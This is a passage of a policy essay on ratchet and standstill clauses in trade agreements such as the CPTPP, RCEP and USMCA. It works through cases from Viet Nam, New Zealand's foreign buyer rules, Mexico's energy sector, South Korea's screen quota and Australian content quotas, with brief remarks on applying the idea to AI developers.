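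*Mobil* supports the footnote only in part. A tribunal might treat a licence as a subordinate measure, as the majority treated the Board's approvals. The Canadian investor could then resist a fundamentally heavier regime for its own port. But the majority compared the guidelines with measures that already applied to the claimants' projects, and no licence had applied to the Japanese investor's project. The footnote appears to go further and treat the licence as a change to the restriction itself, which could benefit investors from every CPTPP country.

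The Japanese investor may have a better argument under most-favoured-nation treatment, which doesn't depend on the ratchet. If the Annex I entry exempts the cap from national treatment but not from most-favoured-nation treatment, the investor can cite the Canadian's licence. So the ministry had good reason to warn officials about generous licences, even if its footnote overstates what the ratchet does.

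The letter is an instruction to Vietnamese officials, not an interpretation by the CPTPP Commission, so it would not bind a tribunal. An investor suing Viet Nam could still quote it. The ministry may have been cautious because provincial offices can issue a licence without considering the treaty, while the national government is responsible for any resulting breach.

### Who pays for a lock on practice

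If lenient practice binds a regulator, its safest course is to enforce every rule to its limit from the first day. When the Board approved Hibernia's plan, it let the operators decide what research was worth doing, and it stepped in when their spending fell. If it had expected its leniency to bind it, it would have been wiser to set a high amount at the start, before anyone knew what the project could usefully spend. Investors would also lose, because officials who cannot withdraw an exception have good reason not to grant one. ABlawg's comment raises the same concern about oil exploration in northern Canada, where the federal government had long accepted vague commitments to local benefits. A territorial government that later took over might be unable to ask for more.

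A serious argument for treating leniency as binding is that an oil company cannot move its platform once it has built it, so a regulator can attract investment with easy terms and tighten them afterward. If leniency never binds, investors have to price in that risk or stay away. But an investor can protect itself by asking for a promise. The *Mobil* tribunal unanimously treated clear assurances as relevant under Article 1105, and it found no evidence that the companies had sought an assurance that the spending requirements would not change. If only deliberate promises bind, a regulator can try a lighter approach for a few years, and an investor knows which terms it can rely on.

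A regulator could also state in each approval that the terms may become stricter. This might have saved the 2004 guidelines in Terra Nova's case, because the majority's comparison depended on what the earlier plans said. It helps less with leniency that predates the lock. The Board approved Hibernia's plan years before NAFTA existed, so it could hardly have drafted the approval with NAFTA in mind. A lock on practice takes the most discretion from regulators that had used the least of their power, and none from a regulator that had always demanded the maximum or an AI developer that had never done more for safety than its framework promised.

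## How have negotiators limited or delayed the ratchet?

A government can best protect itself from a ratchet before it signs the treaty, because afterwards it needs its partners' consent to change its schedule. Negotiators have postponed the ratchet, exempted members or sectors from it, and applied it to only some obligations.

### Postponing the lock

The CPTPP delayed the ratchet for Viet Nam for three years, from 14 January 2019, when the treaty took effect there, to 14 January 2022. Annex 9-I, in the investment chapter published by Global Affairs Canada, contains the rules for those three years, and Annex 10-C has matching rules for services.

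During those three years, Viet Nam was under a standstill, so it could loosen a listed restriction and later tighten it back to its January 2019 level. But it could not take a right or benefit away from a foreign investor that had taken "concrete action" in reliance on it. Concrete action includes putting money into starting or expanding a business and applying for permits and licences, according to a footnote in *Cross-Border Trade in Services*, the chapter text from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Viet Nam also had to give the other members details of any retightening at least 90 days in advance.

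One of Viet Nam's listed restrictions shows how these rules work together. According to the World Trade Institute's copy of the schedule, foreigners could own no more than 49% of an electronic games business, and Viet Nam promised to allow 51% within two years. Suppose it had raised the cap to 65% in mid-2019. A year later, it could have gone back to 49% after giving 90 days' notice. A Japanese company that had already applied for a licence in reliance on the new cap would have kept its right to own 65%, but a company that had not acted on the new cap would have been limited to 49%. From early 2021, the promise would have prevented Viet Nam from setting the cap below 51%. If the 65% cap had still been in place on 14 January 2022, Viet Nam could no longer have lowered it for anyone from a CPTPP country.

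On the day the delay ended, the ratchet therefore also locked in every liberalizing reform that Viet Nam had made since 2019 and not reversed. Ideally, its ministries would have reviewed these reforms in the last months of 2021, but the trade ministry's letter warning them about the ratchet is dated 11 May 2022, almost four months after the delay ended (Center for WTO and International Trade, *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle*, 2022).

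Protecting investors who have already acted seems better targeted than the ratchet. A common argument for a lock is that investors commit money they cannot easily withdraw. Annex 9-I protected those investors but still let Viet Nam end an unsuccessful experiment for everyone else.

The rule has weaknesses, though. An investor has to show that it relied on the looser rule when it acted, which could be hard for a games company that would have settled for 49%. The notice period could also cause a rush of applications, because applying for a permit counts as concrete action and the annexes do not say that the investor must act before the government gives notice. A company that heard about the change from its own government could therefore apply for a permit within the 90 days and claim the old terms.

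Companies cannot enforce this protection themselves in services, because DFAT's text excludes the whole services chapter, including Annex 10-C by name, from arbitration between investors and states. Annex 9-I contains no such exclusion, so an investor could try to bring a claim.

RCEP, the agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, uses a longer and simpler delay for investment. Under Article 10.8, as given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Investment*, ten members accepted a ratchet but postponed it for five years, during which a standstill applies. The ten are Australia, Brunei, China, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Article 10.8 does not require advance notice and has no equivalent of Viet Nam's protection for investors who have acted on a loosening.

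The delay ends in 2027. A general review of the agreement is due in the same year, according to CSIS's *Practical Approach to the 2027 RCEP General Review* (2026). Any loosening still in force when the delay ends will become binding. A government unsure about a recent reform therefore has a reason to cancel it before the deadline, even if it would otherwise have tried it for another year or two.

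A fixed delay also treats reforms unequally. Under the CPTPP, Viet Nam had three years to try out a change made in January 2019 before it locked in, but only a few weeks for one made in December 2021, and changes made since then lock in immediately. A grace period would avoid this by giving the government a fixed time after each voluntary change to reverse it. A reform in 2030 would then get as long a trial as one in 2019. Neither Viet Nam's annexes nor RCEP's Article 10.8 provides for a grace period.

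### Exempting members and choosing sectors

The other five RCEP members (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines) have only a standstill for investment, with no date on which it becomes a ratchet. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are least developed countries, but Indonesia and the Philippines are not, so poverty does not fully explain which countries are on the list. Viet Nam accepted the ratchet, perhaps because it had already accepted one in the CPTPP.

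Investors from these five members can still benefit from the ratchet in the other ten, despite the exemption. An Indonesian investor will be able to rely on Japan's ratchet from 2027, although a Japanese investor will have only a standstill in Indonesia. RCEP's negotiators also excused Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Viet Nam from giving most-favoured-nation treatment, but they denied that treatment to investors from those four countries. They attached no such condition to the ratchet exemption.

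Services have a separate chapter, under which each government could choose between a negative list and a positive one, as the World Trade Institute's *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (2020) shows. Governments that chose a negative list, as Japan and Indonesia did, accepted a ratchet on their listed restrictions immediately. If Japan had listed restrictions on foreign accountants and foreign factories, any loosening for accountants would already be binding, while a loosening for factories would not become binding until 2027.

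Under RCEP, a government that chose a positive list had to mark some of its sectors "FL", for future liberalisation, and the ratchet applies only in those sectors. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar may mark sectors but do not have to. The Center for WTO and International Trade's *Thailand’s commitments on services market liberalization under RCEP* notes that Thailand's schedule clearly identifies its marked sectors.

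A ratchet has to start from the rule actually in force, and a positive list doesn't always record that rule. A government may write a 30% ownership cap in its schedule when its law already allows 49%. In marked sectors, RCEP permits only existing restrictions, so the government would have to enter 49%. If it later raises the cap to 60%, it may not then make the rule more restrictive. RCEP bans reversal directly, whereas the CPTPP's ratchet works by narrowing an exemption.

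RCEP therefore supports Echandi's finding from African agreements that a ratchet can work with a positive list. But a government that marks a sector under RCEP gives up the gap between its schedule and its law on the first day, before it has loosened any restrictions.

A government controls the scope of the ratchet because the ratchet applies only to the sectors it marks. If an official overlooks a sector, that sector stays outside. But Article 8.7 does not say how many sectors a government must mark, so it could mark only those it does not intend to reform. In those sectors, the ratchet would work only as a standstill.

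Governments did mark some commercially valuable sectors. DFAT's November 2020 fact sheet, *Outcomes*, reports that China made ratchet or most-favoured-nation commitments, or both, in sectors including legal services, management consulting and construction. China had not made them in its earlier agreement with Australia. The fact sheet also lists new ratchet commitments by Indonesia in construction and engineering, although Indonesia has only a standstill for investment outside services.

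The choice of sectors is also temporary. Members with positive lists must move to negative lists within six years after the agreement takes effect, or 15 years for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The ratchet will then apply to every restriction they keep in List A, RCEP's version of Annex I. They can still put sectors in List B, its version of Annex II, which has no ratchet. But the new schedule must be at least as liberal as the old one, so a government presumably can't use the change to remove the ratchet from a sector it has already marked.

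RCEP also lets governments disclose their restrictions without locking them in. A member with a positive list must either make commitments on most-favoured-nation treatment or publish a transparency list of the central government's existing restrictions in the sectors where it has made commitments. It must keep the list up to date and give the legal source of each restriction, but the list does not affect its rights or duties, and no other government can bring a dispute over it. A government can therefore report that it now allows 60% without the report itself binding it to 60%. Such a list avoids the problem created by the *Mobil* majority, which gave regulators a reason not to record their leniency in an approval.

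### Keeping a sector out

A government avoids the ratchet most fully by listing a sector in Annex II, because it can then open that sector to foreigners one year and close it the next.

Viet Nam has used the same technique for electricity in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand. A List B entry in ASEAN's *Schedule of Reservations and Non-Conforming Measures for Investment* allows Viet Nam to adopt any measure on generating, transmitting or distributing power. Viet Nam could let foreigners own half of a grid company and later bar new foreign investors without breaching the agreement's rule on national treatment.

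An entry of this kind removes the standstill as well as the ratchet. Foreign investors then have no assurance of keeping even their current treatment, so treaty partners may ask for a lot in return. If a government only wants to be able to undo its own experiments, a standstill alone would be enough, and its partners would give up much less.

The exclusion also has limits. If a CPTPP government expropriates a foreign-owned power company, it must still pay compensation, whatever its Annex II contains. Under RCEP, a government can use a new List B measure to keep out new foreign investors, but not to force an existing investor to sell because of the investor's nationality, unless the original approval allowed this.

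Governments also worry about industries that do not exist yet. In the same ASEAN schedule, Viet Nam reserves the right to adopt any measure in a sector that did not exist in its territory, or that its government did not recognise, when the amended agreement took effect. An activity counts as unrecognised if the national industrial classification did not specifically describe it at that date. Officials therefore do not have to predict new industries, but the agreement will cover a shrinking share of the economy as those industries grow.

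Privatisation raises a related problem, because a government that has always run a service itself may have no restriction on foreigners to list. In its schedule, Viet Nam reserves the right to adopt any measure when it opens an activity previously restricted to designated enterprises. Australia took a narrower approach in its agreement with the United Kingdom. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Annex II* lets Australia adopt any measure when it privatises a state-owned business or transfers a governmental activity to the private sector, but treats that measure as an existing non-conforming measure, which brings it under the rules for Annex I.

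Suppose Australia sold a state railway and limited foreigners to 40% of the shares. It could choose that limit freely, but if it later raised it to 50%, the ratchet would stop it from going back. Under Viet Nam's wording, the government could change the limit in either direction as often as it liked. Australia's wording gives investors more certainty and still lets the government decide the terms of the sale when it knows what it is selling.

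Viet Nam also secured time to correct List A, its list of existing restrictions under the ASEAN agreement. For 24 months after the schedule takes effect, it may add, withdraw or modify entries, provided that the restriction already existed when the amended agreement took effect. Viet Nam can therefore add an old law that a ministry forgot to report, but not a new restriction.

### Locking one obligation but not another

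The Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) would have had a narrower lock, with a standstill and a ratchet on national treatment, unless a party specified otherwise, but not on market access. Twenty-three parties, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, negotiated it outside the WTO from 2013 until they suspended the talks in 2016. They had agreed to use a negative list for national treatment and a positive list for market access.

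Part of the reason for the split was that some participants wanted schedules that resembled those of the GATS, so that the WTO could absorb the agreement later. The split also gave governments much more room to reverse a reform. Suppose a country licensed only five mobile phone companies, then removed the limit and later regretted it. TiSA's ratchet would not have stopped it from restoring the limit, because a quota that applies equally to domestic and foreign companies concerns market access. Under the CPTPP, the country could not restore a quota it had listed in Annex I and then removed.

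Ownership caps, the example officials most often use to explain ratchets, are harder to classify because they can fall under either obligation. Depending on how the final text dealt with the overlap, TiSA's ratchet might not have applied to them at all.

Governments have also put a ratchet in one chapter of an agreement and left it out of another. Australia's 2015 agreement with China has a ratchet for investment, but Australia's own list for services has only a standstill. Its 2020 agreement with Indonesia has a ratchet for services and none for investment. Bargaining probably explains these differences better than any theory of which reforms governments most need to be able to reverse.

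### The dispute over public services

Public-service unions and campaigners object that a ratchet lets one government bind the next. In its *Written Evidence to the International Trade Committee's Inquiry on Trade in Services*, the British campaign group Trade Justice Movement listed ratchet and standstill clauses as a separate concern, alongside public services, the right to regulate, and democratic oversight. Critics typically fear that a government will contract out a service such as water, the results will be poor, and voters will elect a party that promises to take the service back. The treaty would then oblige the new government to leave the market open.

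All treaties bind later governments, so that alone is a weak objection to ratchets. The democratic objection is considerably stronger because, under a ratchet, a minister can create a new international obligation years after ratification by changing a regulation, and parliament may never vote on it. With an ordinary commitment, parliament can read what it is approving when it ratifies.

The European Commission's answer relies on reservations, such as the EU's Annex II entry for drinking water in its agreement with Canada. Under that entry, a European government that lets private companies distribute water can later make the service public again without breaching the ratchet. This is a good answer for water, but it doesn't help with a service that nobody thought to reserve or that a reservation describes too narrowly.

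Trade agreements also exclude services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, but this exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The CPTPP's services chapter defines these as services supplied neither on a commercial basis nor in competition with other suppliers. A free public service with no private competitors would probably qualify. The exclusion probably stops applying once a government lets private companies charge for the same service, which is also when campaigners start to worry about lock-in.

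Whether a ratchet would stop a government from taking a service back also depends on which obligations the ratchet covers. Article 10.5 of the CPTPP treats monopolies as limits on market access. If a government listed a public monopoly in Annex I and then opened the service to private companies, the ratchet would prevent it from restoring the monopoly. TiSA's ratchet probably would not have prevented this, because it left out market access, but it could still have stopped a government from reserving contracts for domestic companies after opening them to foreign ones.

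The campaigners' objection was therefore weaker against TiSA, which helped provoke it, than it is against agreements such as the CPTPP. Under those agreements, a government needs a broad Annex II reservation to be sure it can return a service to public control, and it must obtain the reservation before it knows whether it will ever want to use it.

### What each device locks and which cost it removes

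A ratchet for AI developers could borrow any of these devices, but they solve different problems.

| Device | What it locks, when and for whom | Cost it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay with protection for investors who have acted (Viet Nam in the CPTPP) | Standstill for three years, then a ratchet on all listed restrictions; during the delay, investors who relied on a loosening keep it | Having to make an early reform permanent for everyone before seeing its results |
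| Delay without that protection (ten RCEP members, investment) | Standstill for five years, then a ratchet on listed restrictions | The same, and any duty to investors who acted on a loosening that the government then reverses |
| Standstill only (five RCEP members, investment) | The level on the date the treaty took effect, with no later ratchet | The risk that a voluntary loosening becomes permanent |
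| Sector exclusion (Annex II or List B) | Neither the original level nor later loosenings in the sector, for as long as the entry remains | Losing control of a sensitive or not yet existing sector |
| Lock after privatisation (Australia in its agreement with the United Kingdom) | The terms the government chooses at privatisation, and any later loosening of them | Having to set terms for a sale years in advance |
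| Choice of sectors ("FL" in RCEP) | Existing restrictions and later loosenings, only in the sectors a government marks | Locking in a sector by oversight |
| National treatment only (draft TiSA) | Loosenings of rules that discriminate against foreigners, but not of quotas or monopolies that apply to everyone | Being unable to restore a quota or a public monopoly |
| Correction period (Viet Nam in the ASEAN agreement) | The list of existing restrictions becomes final after 24 months | Losing an old restriction because a ministry forgot to list it |
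| Transparency list (RCEP) | Nothing; the government only discloses its current restrictions | The fear that disclosing a looser practice will make it binding |

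## What happens when a government wants to take a loosening back?

New Zealand has changed its rules on foreign home buyers twice in under ten years. A Labour-led government tightened them ten weeks before the CPTPP took effect, and in 2026 a National-led government loosened them for a small group of investors. Labour opposed the loosening but has conceded that it may not be free to reverse it. That depends more on the legal form of the loosening than on how generous it was.

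### A ban passed just in time

In October 2017, New Zealand's new prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the country would stop most foreigners from buying existing homes. Overseas buyers then bought almost 20% of homes sold in central Auckland and 10% around Queenstown, according to a later Labour Party campaign release, *Kiwi home buyers’ biggest losers in National foreign buyer ban reversal*.

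The eleven countries left in the TPP after the United States withdrew were close to reviving it. The treaty exempts only restrictions that exist on the day it takes effect, so Labour needed its ban on foreign buyers of existing homes in place before then. McBeth, in *NZ to ban foreign buyers of existing homes*, reported that Ardern planned to introduce a bill before Christmas and pass it early the next year. Ardern said the ban would breach only one of New Zealand's existing trade agreements, the one with Singapore. The ban also removed her government's biggest objection to joining the revived treaty.

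New Zealand's ban on certain overseas people buying residential property took effect on 22 October 2018 (UNCTAD, *Prevention of certain people from overseas from buying residential property*, 2018), and the CPTPP took effect on 30 December. If Parliament had taken three months longer, the ban would have been a new measure, and New Zealand would have needed an Annex II entry wide enough to cover it.

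Parliament imposed the ban by adding residential land to the category of "sensitive land" in the Overseas Investment Act 2005, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Ban on most foreign buyers of existing homes passed*. Foreigners already needed government consent to buy sensitive land, and New Zealand had already listed its overseas investment regime in its treaty schedule. A listed law means the law as it stood when the treaty took effect, so the old entry came to cover a ban that did not exist when the other governments agreed to it.

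Singapore's older agreement gave the government no such opening. The final law exempted Singaporeans as well as Australians, and the Treasury's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2025) gives compliance with international obligations as the reason for both exemptions. New Zealand therefore tightened its rules for buyers from most countries but left them unchanged for those protected by an earlier treaty, without anyone having to bring a claim.

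### An exception for rich investors

The National Party opposed the ban from the start. In the 2023 election campaign, it promised to let foreigners buy homes worth NZ$2 million or more and to charge them a 15% tax, according to The Spinoff's *New Zealand's foreign buyer ban has been binned kind of*. National expected the tax to raise NZ$740 million a year. David Parker, who was trade minister when Labour announced the ban, replied in the Labour Party release that such a change "may be irreversible" under New Zealand's trade agreements.

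National won the election but needed the support of New Zealand First, a nationalist party that had helped Labour pass the ban. New Zealand First blocked the plan in the coalition talks. In September 2025 the government announced a much narrower plan, which New Zealand First accepted.

The change concerns people who hold one of three investor visas. The main one, the Active Investor Plus visa, offers residence to those who invest at least NZ$5 million in higher-risk assets over three years, or NZ$10 million in safer ones over five. Under the first option, investors need to spend only 21 days a year in the country. But the 2018 rules required residents to live in New Zealand for about half the year before they could buy a home, so an investor could meet every condition of the visa and still be unable to buy one.

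These investors can now buy or build one home worth more than NZ$5 million. The home's price does not count towards the investment their visa requires. The Treasury counts 10,415 homes worth that much, 0.53% of the total. Farms and other sensitive land stay under the old rules. The law received Royal Assent on 19 December 2025 (Sussman and Vulangi, 2025, *Overseas Investment Act update*) and took effect on 6 March 2026.

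Buyers still have to apply for consent, but LINZ, the government's land agency, told investors in *Investor visa holders will soon be able to buy a home* (2025) that it would generally decide within five working days. The application fee is NZ$2,040 for an existing home and NZ$3,500 for a new one.

The Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, objected that investors who spent less than half their time in New Zealand would leave the homes empty. He also argued that higher prices at the top of the market would push up prices further down. But when asked, he did not promise to repeal the exception. In RNZ's *Why Labour might struggle to repeal the government's foreign buyer plan* (2025), he recalled that Labour had passed the ban before the CPTPP and several other agreements took effect, and said a Labour government would "need to look very closely" at whether it could reverse the exception and still comply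 with them.

### Is the exception really locked?

New Zealand listed its overseas investment law, then amended it to add an exception that treats some foreigners better. The argument for a lock is that this exception is like the port country's increase in its ownership cap from 49% to 65%, so repealing the exception would be a breach.

New Zealand's schedules complicate this because they are generally understood to divide investment screening into two parts. The Annex I entry lists the categories of investment that need government approval, including investment in sensitive land. An Annex II entry reserves the right to adopt or maintain any criteria for approving those investments. If that is right, the ratchet applies to the categories New Zealand screens, but New Zealand can loosen or tighten the approval criteria as often as it likes.

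The investor exception changes only the criteria for consent. Residential land is still sensitive land, and the investor still needs consent, but Parliament has made it easier for people with certain visas to get consent for certain houses. If Labour raised the threshold to NZ$10 million, or went back to requiring six months a year in the country, it would be changing the criteria again, and Annex II would cover the change.

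So the 2025 exception is probably not locked, at least under the CPTPP. Hipkins was right to be careful, but Parker's 2023 warning was about a different plan. If National had let foreigners buy homes above NZ$2 million without consent, it would have taken those homes out of the screened categories, and the ratchet would have applied if a later government had tried to put them back.

The design of the wider reform is consistent with this reading. The investor exception was part of a bill that made it easier to get consent for many kinds of investment. LINZ's *Updated Overseas Investment Act in effect* stresses that the scope of screening has not changed, only the way the agency screens some less sensitive assets. The Treasury's *Overseas Investment (National Interest Test and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* (2025), a disclosure statement for Parliament, records that officials consulted the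 foreign ministry to make sure the bill fitted the "policy space preserved in trade agreements" for screening. That statement dates from May 2025, before ministers added the investor exception, so it does not prove that anyone checked the exception.

The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) compares two ways to relax the regime. The first would screen only investments that might threaten national security or public order, which would end screening for many assets. The second would keep screening everything on the existing list but start from the assumption that an investment should go ahead. The Treasury narrowly preferred the first because it would attract more investment, although it rated that option "very inflexible". Cabinet chose the second, which the Treasury said "maintains policy space to reintroduce tighter screening".

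One would expect officials to write that if they had a ratchet in mind. If New Zealand stopped screening a category, it might be unable to start again unless it could rely on a treaty exception for security or public order. If it kept screening the category but readily approved most applications, it could become strict again later. The link to the CPTPP is still an inference, because Cabinet's reason for keeping the scope of screening is withheld from the published document under the section of the Official Information Act that protects legal advice.

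Keeping this flexibility means that investors have to apply and pay for consent, even though officials decline only about 2% of transactions, by the Treasury's own figures. For the new house purchases, the Treasury expected the check to mainly involve looking up the address to see whether the property adjoined a sensitive site. An outright exemption would have been simpler for investors, but Cabinet never considered one. The Treasury attributes this to the coalition's promise to keep the ban, which may be the whole explanation. Whatever the motive, the consent requirement is probably also what keeps the exception reversible.

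One reason for doubt is that an arbitrator might decide that an almost automatic consent is no longer really a criterion for approval, and that New Zealand has in substance stopped screening these purchases. The *Mobil* majority was willing to look past the form of a regime to its effect on investors. I don't expect this argument to succeed while officials can still refuse consent, but it gets stronger as the check gets closer to a formality.

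The other doubt is about New Zealand's other trade agreements, whose schedules may divide screening differently. Parker also claimed that most-favoured-nation clauses would extend any new rights under the CPTPP to buyers from China and the European Union. The claim comes from a campaign release, which is weak evidence, and whether it is right depends on what New Zealand reserved in each treaty.

### What a new ban would risk

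If Labour restored the full ban and the treaty did turn out to lock in the loosening, another CPTPP government could start a dispute if it cared enough about the market in NZ$5 million houses. Investors from some CPTPP countries could try arbitration, but they would have to challenge the new law itself, because New Zealand's screening decisions are exempt from such claims. Ardern tried to remove investor claims from the treaty altogether, and New Zealand has signed side letters with several members that exclude or limit claims by each other's investors.

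An investor would also have to show that a house was an investment. The CPTPP defines an investment as an asset with characteristics such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of gain or the assumption of risk. A NZ$6 million house in Queenstown might well qualify, particularly if the owner rented it out for most of the year, but it is less certain that a family home would.

Many of the people affected could not use the CPTPP. According to RNZ, about 40% of applicants for the Active Investor Plus visa come from the United States, which is outside the CPTPP and has no free trade agreement with New Zealand. A Labour government could therefore exclude American buyers whatever the ratchet required. If it wanted to avoid all risk, it could ban everyone except investors from CPTPP countries, as it exempted Singaporeans in 2018, though voters might find that hard to understand.

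Investors who had already bought would probably keep their homes, since the 2018 ban was not retrospective. If a government took the same approach again, few investors would have a measurable loss, but some would be unable to sell their home and buy another. The Treasury notes that this happened to some holders of the older investor visas who bought before 2018.

The strongest complaint would come from people who had invested but not yet bought a house. The government introduced the exception partly to attract more applicants, so someone might put NZ$5 million into New Zealand companies in 2026 to buy a house in 2027. If the government withdrew the exception in between, that person would have invested in reliance on it. Viet Nam's transitional rule under the CPTPP would have protected such an investor if investing for the visa counted as concrete action. New Zealand's schedule has no equivalent,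 but a government could write the same protection into its repeal law.

Labour could also leave the exception in place and deal with its effects. Hipkins's main complaint was that the houses would be empty. A tax on empty houses that applied to every owner would not need an exemption from the treaty. Nobody has proposed it as the answer, presumably because it would annoy New Zealanders with holiday homes.

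### After the 2026 election

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026, and neither side won a majority. In the final count, the governing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats and the Labour-led bloc won 58, according to AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election Leaves Centrist Newcomer* (2026). Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament, won the other seven. Hipkins appeared to concede defeat, since Opportunity's support would not be enough to put him in office.

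By 1 December there was still no new government. A group of Māori leaders urged Labour to form one with New Zealand First, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, which together would have 70 seats, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*. Hipkins said Labour's position had not changed.

Both combinations need New Zealand First, which has 12 seats. It supported the ban in 2018, blocked National's tax plan in 2023 and accepted the investor exception in 2025 on the ground that the ban remained. A government that depends on it seems unlikely to lift the ban or repeal the exception, so the question of whether the exception is locked may go unanswered for years. Labour acted early in 2018, and since 2025 it has held back from promising a repeal, although the lock it worries about may not exist.

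### Mexico reverses and waits for a claim

Mexico has tried to take back a much larger opening. In December 2013 it amended its constitution to let private companies, including foreign ones, produce oil and gas and compete in generating electricity. Until then it had reserved most of this business for two state companies, Pemex in oil and the Federal Electricity Commission (CFE) in power. Mexico then negotiated the TPP with the new rules in place, and its schedule reflected them. Where it listed the remaining restrictions in Annex I, it could not restore the old monopolies without breaching its obligations to CPTPP members.

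The United States obtained something similar in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Mexico took no specific reservation for energy. On its own, that omission would have left even the restrictions Mexico kept in 2013 open to challenge. Article 32.11 partly offsets this by letting Mexico adopt or maintain measures in sectors where it took no specific reservation, but only to the extent that they are consistent with the least restrictive treatment it could apply under treaties it had already ratified, including the CPTPP.

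Under this cross-reference, a panel deciding whether Mexico may close part of its energy sector to an American company therefore has to determine what restrictions Mexico could place on a Japanese one. If the CPTPP's ratchet prevents Mexico from imposing a restriction on Japanese companies, Mexico arguably can't impose it on American or Canadian companies either.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, weeks before the CPTPP took effect, and wanted to restore the state companies to their old position. In 2021 his government changed the electricity law so that the grid operator would take power from CFE's plants before private ones, even when private power was cheaper. Mexican courts suspended the change. In July 2022 the United States and Canada requested consultations under the USMCA, the first formal step towards a panel. They objected to Mexico's treatment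 of private energy companies in general, including long permit delays.

The complaint did not depend on the ratchet. Mexico had favoured CFE, a state company, over its competitors, including Mexican firms, but it had not put back a limit on foreign ownership or formally restored a monopoly. The United States could argue that CFE was a domestic investor, so American companies received worse treatment than a Mexican one. That is an ordinary national treatment claim, and it would have been available even if Mexico had never loosened its rules. A ratchet helps most when a government openly restores an old restriction, and much less when the government leaves the market formally open but runs it in favour of its own company.

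American companies with certain government contracts in energy could also go to arbitration under the USMCA. Canada stayed out of that part of the agreement, but its investors could go to arbitration under the CPTPP.

More than two years after the requests, neither government had asked for a panel. In October 2024, under President Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico amended its constitution again. The amendment changed Pemex and CFE from state companies with a commercial mandate into public enterprises and gave CFE priority over private companies in electricity. Private firms can still generate power, so Mexico has not returned to its pre-2013 position. But it made the change while two treaty partners had an open complaint about a weaker version of the same policy.

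Mexico thus reversed part of its opening and accepted the risk of a claim, which could have led to tariffs on its exports to the United States if it lost. The United States also needed Mexico's help on migration and drugs, and may have judged that an open complaint was more useful than a ruling. Its decision not to seek a ruling is therefore weak evidence of who would have won.

### South Korea cuts its film quota first

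South Korea required every cinema to show Korean films on at least 146 days a year. American studios had objected to this screen quota for years, and the United States treated it as an obstacle to a trade agreement. In January 2006 South Korea announced that it would halve the quota to 73 days. The two governments opened trade negotiations days later, and the cut took effect that July.

South Korea cut the quota from 146 days to 73 as one of its concessions to get the talks started. There was no agreement yet, so the ratchet played no part in the cut. It then listed the 73-day quota in Annex I of the agreement, and since the agreement took effect in March 2012, South Korea has been unable to return to 146 days without a breach.

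Without the agreement, South Korea could have restored the old quota, because the 1947 GATT expressly allows countries to reserve screen time for domestic films. The film industry understood what it was losing, and directors and actors protested in the streets. In the long run, the choice of annex mattered more than the number of days. South Korea's negotiators could have tried to put the quota in Annex II, which would have let a later government raise it if Korean films lost their audience.

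The United States could complain if South Korea raised the quota again, and an American company that owned Korean cinemas might be able to bring its own claim. Neither has needed to, because South Korea kept the quota at 73 days and subsidised its film-makers instead, partly with money from a levy on cinema tickets. The agreement's main investment and services obligations do not cover subsidies, so the government can still raise or lower them.

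### Australia regulates the next medium instead

Australia's agreement with the United States, in force since 2005, splits Australia's local content rules between the two annexes. Annex I contains the older quotas for commercial television. The main quota requires 55% of programmes between 6 a.m. and midnight to be Australian. Annex II covers newer media, including what the agreement calls interactive audio and video services, and lets Australia introduce rules for them later, subject to conditions.

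In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most television production, the government suspended the separate quotas for drama, documentaries and children's programmes but kept the 55% quota. Broadcasters could not have met the narrower quotas anyway, so the suspension was sensible whatever the treaty required. But it raised the question of whether a temporary concession changes the measure, which Viet Nam's trade ministry later answered cautiously.

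Australia could resume enforcing quotas that had stayed in law. But if the government amended the rules to remove them, the amended rules would become the baseline, even if everyone had described the change as temporary. Annex I has no exception for emergencies of this kind.

In January 2021, after the suspension, the government replaced the separate quotas with a single points scheme that let broadcasters meet their obligation with the types of programme they preferred. They no longer had to make any children's programmes. A later government that wanted to bring back a fixed quota for children's television would have to argue either that the points scheme was no less restrictive overall, or that the agreement's exemption still allowed the old quota. The first argument has the same weakness as the port country's claim that its licence test was more open on balance.

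By then, children were watching streaming services, which had no quota. Labor promised one before it took office in 2022 and then delayed it, partly because of concern about the agreement with the United States. In November 2025, Parliament passed a law requiring streaming services with at least one million Australian subscribers to spend 10% of their total Australian expenditure, or 7.5% of their Australian revenue, on new local programmes.

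If this law falls within Annex II, the ratchet does not apply, but Annex II still limits what Australia can do. The entry allows measures on interactive services when the government finds that Australian content is not readily available to Australian consumers. American companies could argue that viewers already have plenty of Australian programmes, or that a duty to spend money goes further than a duty to make programmes available. They would have to persuade their own government to bring the case, since the agreement has no investor arbitration.

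Australia has thus regulated in another way that is easier to reverse. If a future government found that the spending rule was driving up production costs, it could repeal the rule, see what happened to local drama, and then reintroduce the rule within the limits of Annex II. It could not do the same with the 55% television quota.

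## What does the lock gain, and does it make governments more cautious?

Australia set up its new rule for streaming services so that a later government could withdraw it and then bring it back. A ratchet removes that choice. Its defenders argue that, in return, foreign companies will invest more in a market that governments cannot close again, and that governments do better when they cannot give in to the next lobby. Economists have tried to measure the effect on trade. The drawback is much harder to measure: a government may be afraid to open a market that it can never close again.

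### What permanence is worth to an investor

Suppose a foreign company has to spend 100 to set up in a new market, where it would earn 14 a year for ten years. If the market stays open, the company earns 140. If the law is the same when the company decides, but there is an even chance that the government will shut it out after five years, it can expect only 105, which hardly justifies the investment.

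Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries, use this reasoning in *The Value of Market Access and National Treatment Commitments in Services Trade Agreements* (2018). They expect guarantees to matter most when a company has high fixed costs or must spend money it cannot recover if it leaves. A binding promise should then increase trade even if no restriction changes.

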